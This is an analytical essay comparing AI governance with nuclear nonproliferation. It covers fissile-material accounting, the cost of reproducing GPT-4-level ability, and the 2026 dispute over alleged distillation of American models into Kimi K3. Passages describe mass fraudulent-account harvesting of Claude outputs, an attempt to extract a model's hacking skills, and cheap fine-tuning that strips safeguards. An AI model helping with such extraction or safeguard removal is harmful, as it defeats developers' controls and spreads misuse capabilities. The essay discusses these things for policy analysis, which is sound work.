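# AI nonproliferation without a fissile material: which demands can still be enforced

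## What nuclear nonproliferation controls, and what AI lacks

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. Its main instruments are the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), export controls by the countries that supply nuclear equipment, and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

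Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) look to this record as a model. OpenAI's founders have written that the world will probably need something like an IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, finds the comparison useful but easy to overextend. How far it holds depends on whether AI has anything that inspectors could count the way they count nuclear material.

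### Fissile material and how inspectors account for it

In a nuclear explosion, a neutron splits the nucleus of an atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Only a fissile material can sustain this chain reaction in a bomb, which in practice means plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235 (isotopes are variants of an element that differ in weight). Neither material can be mined in usable form. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces.

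Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually in centrifuges that spin uranium gas at high speed. A single centrifuge achieves very little, so operators link thousands of them in a cascade, with each stage feeding the next. In 2000, Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of about 100 parts each, or roughly a million parts in total (Laufer 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). Producing plutonium is no less demanding, because a reactor has to irradiate uranium fuel and a reprocessing plant then has to extract the plutonium from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

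Fissile material is hard to produce in secret. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or require large, visible plants, whereas a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material. It is a chokepoint because every weapon maker needs it, few can supply it, and inspectors can count it.

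The counting resembles an audit. A plant declares its stock and every later change to it, and inspectors measure what is there:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts an accounting period with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure only 82, the operator has to explain the missing 8. Seals, cameras and laboratory samples guard against obvious tricks such as overstating shipments, using dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from a neighbouring plant during an inspection.

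Eight kilograms is also the "significant quantity" whose loss IAEA inspectors are meant to detect. The agency's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Inspectors aim to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period and that nobody has removed one all at once during the year. How quickly they must detect a loss depends on the "conversion time", the agency's estimate of how long a state with everything else prepared would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

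| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Either material as a pure compound, such as an oxide | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

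These thresholds are open to dispute, though their critics also argue in terms of kilograms. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects the common belief that they are the minimum for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, goes much further and wants the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut by a factor of about eight, a position restated in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. If the critics are right, a state could divert enough material for a weapon without being detected.

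A larger weakness is that an audit covers only what a state declares. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, though in the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT they cover only selected facilities. Iraq ran a large secret nuclear programme that inspectors mostly missed until 1991. In response, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but binds only the states that accept it (about 140 when Robichaud wrote).

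### How nuclear knowledge spread

Governments had much less success in keeping the bomb's design secret. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began testing whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry over which country would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has reconstructed the project's history from declassified records.

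The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the open literature and unclassified computing help, but were ordered to stay away from anything secret. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions couldn't reveal whether they were on the right track. They were asked to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country might build in small numbers.

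They chose plutonium implosion, in which shaped explosives crush a plutonium core, over the uranium gun design used at Hiroshima, which they thought they could have finished much sooner. They had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. Dobson later recalled a Livermore weapons designer, James Frank, telling them that their design would have produced an explosion of the same order as Hiroshima.

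Not everyone accepts that verdict. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes a critique by F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain that was printed with the original report. They found that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and they judged the physicists' confidence in the yield unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein finds nothing in the summary report to imply that anyone except the three physicists expected the design to work as planned. Censors have blacked out most of the technical content, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have been good enough, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that understanding passes between countries much less easily than blueprints do. Scholars call what blueprints leave out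 tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down.

The experiment's budget is the part that matters for nonproliferation. A handful of people with a library produced the design, or something near it, but making the plutonium would have required an industry. Plutonium was the main expense in a supporting estimate. To make 50 kilograms, the imaginary country would need a 200-megawatt reactor, uranium and plutonium processing plants, several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. The facilities would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

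A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s, according to Laufer. Even with stolen designs, a trained insider and the full backing of its government, Pakistan needed roughly a decade to produce the material. Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Intelligence services had noticed Khan early. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him, but then missed his shift from buying to selling.

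Of Khan's customers, Libya got the least for its money. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes its dealings in detail. Khan first offered centrifuge technology in 1984, but the Libyans declined because they thought the industrial demands were beyond them. They bought technical information around 1990 and were disappointed with it. In 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges and components for 200 more, and by October 2000 they had successfully tested one machine. They then ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better model. Parts for these began to arrive in quantity in late 2002, but without any of the rotating components. The network also supplied documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a German ship, the *BBC China*, carrying parts for another 1,000 centrifuges, and in December Libya gave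 up the programme. After two decades of work on enrichment, Libya said it had not produced any enriched uranium, and the agency found no evidence to contradict this.

Libya also lacked engineers and machine shops, so scarce material alone doesn't explain this failure. But these were all shortages of people or physical goods, and a navy can stop a shipment of parts. Designs were harder to control. The IAEA noted with concern that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon designs, was in electronic form and therefore easy to pass on.

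### Why only nine

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or more nuclear powers by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had just given him a list of eight states that might acquire the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did, although they had the industry to do so.

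Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the forecasters assumed the barriers were technical and that any state able to build a bomb would do so. Most states decided that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits, though about two dozen countries still keep some capacity to build one as a hedge. The United States and the Soviet Union protected or disciplined their allies to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons, supplier countries tightened their exports after India's 1974 test, and states that cheated faced the threat of sanctions and air strikes. Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these measures.

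If he is right, the chokepoint explains only part of the record, and advocates of AI controls should not assume that a technology spreads to everyone who can afford it. The two explanations are also connected, because controls on material made a weapons programme slow and expensive, which influenced governments' decisions about whether to pursue one. Inspections also gave a government some reason to believe that its neighbour was abstaining too. Allison and Herzog say that proliferation requires both willingness and opportunity.

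Choice explains why Sweden has no nuclear weapons better than it explains why terrorists have none. No treaty binds terrorists, and the price and scarcity of fissile material presumably did more to stop them. Lack of interest may also have played a part. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the political scientist John Mueller notes that al-Qaeda allegedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction.

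### The parts of an AI capability

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the program on data. To produce weights that give a model some capability, such as finding flaws in software, a developer needs ideas, data, computing power and skilled people.

Ideas are the easiest to copy. Once a researcher publishes a training method, every competent laboratory can use it, and employees who leave a company can take its secret methods with them. Anyone with access to data can duplicate it, though the owner may guard it. Skilled people cannot be copied, but they change jobs and teach others.

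Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, is the only physical input to AI. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. A very capable model requires large data centres full of specialised chips that few companies can make. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, consider this the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear technology, and Robichaud also identifies computation as AI's most likely limiting factor. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) accepts that chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium but argues that they are not close enough, because people smuggle them, rival manufacturers can catch up, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

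A model's weights, its trained parameters, are stored in a file. A company can keep that file on its own servers and sell only the model's answers, or it can publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Publication is irreversible in practice because the publisher cannot recall the copies. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply strip out a model's safeguards by training it a little further. Unlike Libya, which had Khan's blueprints for a bomb but no enriched uranium to put in one, someone who downloads a set of weights has the finished product of another developer's data, compute and labour. They need only enough chips to run the model and enough skill to use it.

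A rival without a stronger model's weights can still make some progress through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs.

Nuclear inspection is also easier because a country can generate electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. Klyman and Piliero stress that nothing similar separates harmless from harmful AI, since the model that helps a chemist find a drug may help someone else find a nerve agent. The nuclear distinction exists but is less clear than they suggest, because the NPT lets states run their own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes. Nuclear programmes are also few and belong to states, while companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models produced by companies in 2023 and two by governments. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues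 expect that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread will become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether compute can serve as a chokepoint depends on what a rule is meant to keep scarce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two aims that people tend to conflate in public debate. A frontier target applies only to the most capable systems at any given time. A fixed-capability target is meant to permanently prevent one level of ability, such as the skill to attack a power grid, from becoming widespread.

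Frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, have required more and more compute, while the compute needed for any given ability has fallen. It falls because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a unit of compute yields, keeps rising. As an illustration, if efficiency doubled every year, an ability that takes 1,000 units of compute today would take about 31 in five years and about one in ten years. A rule that applied only to very large computing clusters would continue to cover frontier models but would soon stop covering that ability.

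Toner asks readers to imagine the same thing happening to the bomb. If building one took less uranium, at a lower enrichment, each year, inspectors could at first track large stocks and advanced plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. The amounts in the IAEA's table have not shrunk in this way.

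Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, and the lag is the time it takes to spread from a frontier model to models that others control. Estimates of the lag vary partly because people measure different things. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, but they count public models that are too large for a laptop. They conclude that controls on access are brittle because a single breakthrough in cheaper training could defeat them.

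Toner favours modest measures to lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and its wide availability. During that time, hospitals can repair their software and governments can stockpile protective equipment. One such measure is staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to selected users, often defenders, before the public. She concedes that very fast progress could make the buffer too short to be of much use, and her argument excludes frontier targets and the danger of AI escaping human control. A use-based rule avoids the problem of access by regulating what people do with AI, whichever model they use.

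### What to ask of a demand

Campaigners and legislators now ask for chip controls, release delays, limits on open weights, pauses, liability and bans on particular uses. Whether any of these can be enforced depends on the answers to five questions, and the nuclear case provides examples of good answers.

- **What scarce thing does it control?** For the bomb, plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A demand on AI may take hold of chips, weights or access to a company's servers. A use-based rule controls nothing scarce and relies on finding the person responsible.
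- **How many actors must comply?** Nonproliferation has to bind fewer than 200 governments and a small circle of suppliers.
- **How would anyone see a breach?** Material goes missing from an account, or a satellite photographs a plant. A copied file leaves the original where it was.
- **Does one failure undo it?** Khan's theft was a disaster for the regime, yet each of his customers still had to make its own uranium. After one publication of a model's weights, nobody who wants them has to repeat the training.
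- **How soon does it lose force?** The IAEA first published its significant quantities for uranium in 1980 and still uses them, whereas a compute threshold for a fixed capability begins to go out of date on the day a legislature adopts it.

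## How GPT-4's abilities became cheap to reproduce

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a report that it cost up to $100 million. No other model beat GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024 (The Decoder, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*). GPT-4's level of ability has since become far cheaper to reach, and its price history gives some idea of how long a fixed capability stays scarce.

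### What GPT-4's level costs now

Anyone who wants a model as capable as GPT-4 can download one or train one, and downloading became possible first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, compares models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index averages ten widely used tests. GPT-4 scores 21.5, and Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in July 2024, scores at least 25, so an open-weight model had matched GPT-4 within sixteen months of GPT-4's release. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged about four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

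Llama 3.1 405B was expensive to train, and its 405 billion parameters were far too many for a home computer. Later models reached the same level with much less compute. MIRI's post finds that the least training compute used to score 20 or more fell by a factor of about 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a different mix of tests and finds a tenfold yearly fall for a band of scores that includes GPT-4's. Each trend depends on a dozen models or fewer, and the compute figures are estimates, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive. If the 8.6 figure is right, the compute needed had fallen about 150-fold by July 2025, to a little over 10²³ FLOP.

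If GPT-4 cost $100 million and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, an equivalent training run would have cost roughly $300,000 in July 2025. On the more cautious assumption that efficiency triples each year, it would have cost about $3.5 million. Extending the same trends to October 2026 gives between $15,000 and $600,000, though the data behind those trends stop in 2025. These figures cover only the final training run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

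The hardware needed to run such a model has shrunk too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. GPT-4 was by then more than two years old. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, claims that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, a somewhat stronger successor to GPT-4. His chart covers only one programming test, which is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable overall.

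Prices have also fallen for customers who pay a company for access. MIRI calculates that the lowest price per token (a word or part of a word) at GPT-4's level fell about 20-fold a year between March 2023 and August 2025. That overstates the saving, because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of working before they answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scores higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth of the training compute. But it costs more to use, because its price per token is similar and it needs many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues, whom the post cites, allowed for the extra tokens and found that the price of a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

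### Why the biggest spenders stay ahead

Falling costs do not simply let everyone catch up. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a model that they adapted from earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on data. A developer's money buys computing power at the going price of hardware, and algorithms turn that computing power into performance:

*performance = algorithms(hardware(investment))*

As both steps improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, including for the largest spenders, which they call the performance effect.

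They illustrate this with a large company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". The large company can after one round of improvements, the smaller firm after two, and the individual after three. By then the large company is well beyond X. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first among a few big developers, which makes Toner's adaptation buffer possible.

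The pattern has exceptions. Where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, the leaders eventually can't improve further, so others catch up. Some narrow but dangerous abilities may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in the same year.

Later measurements support the performance effect. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the frontier has risen by about 0.55 points a year. They estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed constant, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. Efficiency gains have therefore probably produced about half of the frontier's advance, while also making older abilities cheap to reproduce.

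GPT-4's history fits the access effect less well. In the simple version of their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only what they train themselves, but they acknowledge that published weights break this assumption. Models at GPT-4's level first became widely available because Meta, one of the largest spenders, published the weights of one.

Better algorithms also appear to help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the training run. Most of the measured progress came from the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and quantity of data. For a very small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold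 gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. If this holds generally, individuals benefit less from the access effect than the headline rates suggest, and large companies benefit more from the performance effect.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this bias towards large runs as settled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is more cautious, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. That caution seems right, also because the experiments left out improvements in later stages of training, which have mattered a great deal since 2024.

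### How fast efficiency rises

The best-known estimate of gains in algorithmic efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 3 times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses it, though most newer estimates are higher.

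| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× (with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, excluding distilled ones | about 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI newsletter | All stages of training; the author's guess | about 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |

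The ranges are wide because the evidence is thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare old and new models. The calculation by Ho and colleagues shows how much can hang on a few models. They assume that

*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of a developer's methods. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which give a factor of about 6. But they could estimate *k* from only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone would give a yearly gain of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone would give 20.

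MIRI's method is simpler. For each score in a series, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. By these lines, the compute needed to reach a score fell by a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of nearly 60.

A critic in the comments on the post objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. The author removed both, which lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim but still thought that such scattered slopes showed the method to be unreliable. They disagreed much less about the likely future than about the method. The author expected the compute needed to reach a single score to fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold.

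Much of the remaining gap comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues leave out models made by distillation because they study how better methods advance the frontier, while MIRI's author includes them to study how quickly others can catch up. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, which the pioneer did not. For nonproliferation, the speed of catching up matters more, since anyone trying to acquire a dangerous capability would take a shortcut. Even so, a factor of 60 is a poor default, because the yearly falls measured at GPT-4's own level were by factors of about 9 and 10.

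### How long a price barrier lasts

These rates make it possible to estimate when a given budget will be enough. If a capability costs *C* today and its cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will cost *C/gᵗ* after *t* years. Setting that equal to a budget *B* gives

*t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)*

The factor *g* combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computing per dollar every two years, or about 1.4 times a year. More recent sources are close to this: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3 and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 1.5. For a capability that costs $1 billion to train today, a rate of 1.4 gives these waiting times:

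| Efficiency gain per year | Combined with hardware | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2× | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 6× | 8.4× | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 10× | 14× | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 60× | 84× | 1.0 | 2.1 |

By the same formula, a policy that made training ten times more expensive would delay a buyer with a fixed budget by only about 1.6 years at the slowest rate in the table and six months at the fastest. For the same reason, *The Closing Window* (2026) expects governments would have to keep lowering compute thresholds.

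The results depend on the assumed rate. At the low end of the range from Ho and colleagues, algorithms do not improve at all and the cost takes almost 14 years to fall from $1 billion to $10 million, compared with about 13 months at the high end. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but algorithms that work best in large training runs may help less as the run shrinks. Where the saving comes from distillation, someone must first pay to train the stronger model.

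A model can match GPT-4's test scores without matching its ability, because developers tune models to popular tests and test questions leak into training data. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to be tuned this way, so the real lag may be longer than the measured one. In MIRI's data, EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, scores at least 25, above GPT-4. The critic of the post's method could not explain that result. The score does not establish that so small a model knows as much as GPT-4 or handles unfamiliar work as well. The index also favours recent models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023.

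The formula gives only the cost of making a model, and using it also takes chips. This may be a small obstacle for a single task. MIRI's post cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 per success. But Pilz and colleagues point out that the number of copies someone can run at once depends on how much compute they have. A person with one gaming card can get help with a single attack, while running thousands of copies continuously still requires a data centre or an account with a company that owns one.

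## Kimi K3 and the attempt to stop distillation

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, it was the largest open language model yet and beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several tests, including programming. It trailed the companies' flagships, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a week the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable by distillation, which can transfer part of a model's ability even if its developer keeps the weights secret.

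### The dispute over K3

In its announcement, quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some critics on social media suspected the company of tuning K3 to popular tests. The price was still attractive, at $15 per million tokens of output against $50 for Fable, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Within days Moonshot had to stop registering new users because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

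On 21 July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", as Fedasiuk (2026) recounts in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale and had used it on Fable. The White House also accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips that American export rules bar from China.

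Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the American accusations had no evidence or legal basis and ignored how quickly Chinese models had followed American ones. It added that many American companies distil Chinese models themselves.

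At least one American laboratory, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate training data for its Inkling model, Fortune reports. But Washington objects to covert collection of model outputs on an industrial scale, and Kratsios accepted that distillation has legitimate uses.

### How distillation works

Once pretraining has given a language model its basic abilities, post-training improves its performance on particular kinds of task. Distillation from a commercial model belongs mainly to post-training, and in outline it has five steps:

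1. The developer starts with a "student", a pretrained model of its own or one that it has downloaded.
2. It collects questions or tasks in the areas that it wants to improve, such as programming.
3. It puts them to a stronger "teacher" model and stores the answers, with the working if the teacher shows it.
4. It throws out bad answers. A computer can run a piece of code or check a sum, while an essay needs a human or another model to grade it.
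5. It trains the student on the remaining questions and answers, adjusting the student's weights until the teacher's answers become more probable.

In the last step the developer minimises a quantity called the loss:

*loss = −Σ ln p(next token of the teacher's answer)*

Here *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote, given the question and the answer so far. A token assigned a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one assigned 0.9 adds 0.1. A company that distils its own model can also train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, but outsiders generally have only the text.

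The set of examples used for distillation can be small. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, already a capable model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

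Distillation works best for skills that a worked example can show and that the student almost has, such as breaking a problem into steps or using a software tool. Fedasiuk credits it with helping Chinese laboratories get reasoning behaviour started. It transfers broad knowledge poorly, because the student learns little about subjects the questions don't cover. A weak student may also learn the form of a good answer without reliably producing correct ones, and it will learn any of the teacher's mistakes that filtering misses. Reuters notes that the method cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied on it too heavily would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

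### What is alleged and what is established

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It then wrote to two senators about Alibaba (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*). On 10 September it accused seven Chinese companies, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures.

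| When Anthropic made the claim | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | over 16 million in total |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million, April to June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
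| September 2026 | Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | over 3.4 million, June and July |

The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so they cannot be added together. The figures are also not proof that distillation grew tenfold in half a year, since Anthropic may have become better at finding it. Anthropic can observe the traffic on its own servers, so its claim that these exchanges took place is credible, but it has to infer who was behind the accounts and what they did with the answers. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its records.

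The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published two days before Anthropic's September report. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and called DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

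The agencies' entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list source models and skills without presenting the evidence, and some details are odd. The DeepSeek entry includes GPT-5 among the models that the company supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't mention any. The Moonshot entry includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

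Anthropic's disclosures give only limited support to the claim that Moonshot copied Fable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports only one misuse case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, an instance of illicit distillation. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found its defences too strong and turned to Opus 4.6. If that is the case Anthropic meant, its report does not show that Moonshot copied Fable.

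K3's answers have also raised suspicion. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its responses. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. It does not establish which Claude model wrote the text, how Moonshot obtained it or how much K3 gained from it, and plenty of Claude's writing is on the open web. Screenshots from Moonshot's own service are weaker evidence. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude, mostly to Opus, and presented the replies as Kimi's. Some people who believed they were questioning Kimi may therefore have been questioning Claude.

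The ministry's timing argument does not clear Moonshot either. A very short interval between Fable and K3 would rule out a long pretraining run on Fable's answers, but post-training on them can take much less time.

Reuters has the best evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, because much of it comes from the developers themselves. In November 2026 it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models. The review shows that the practice is common, but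 not whether Moonshot used Fable for K3 or whether Beijing knew of any covert campaign.

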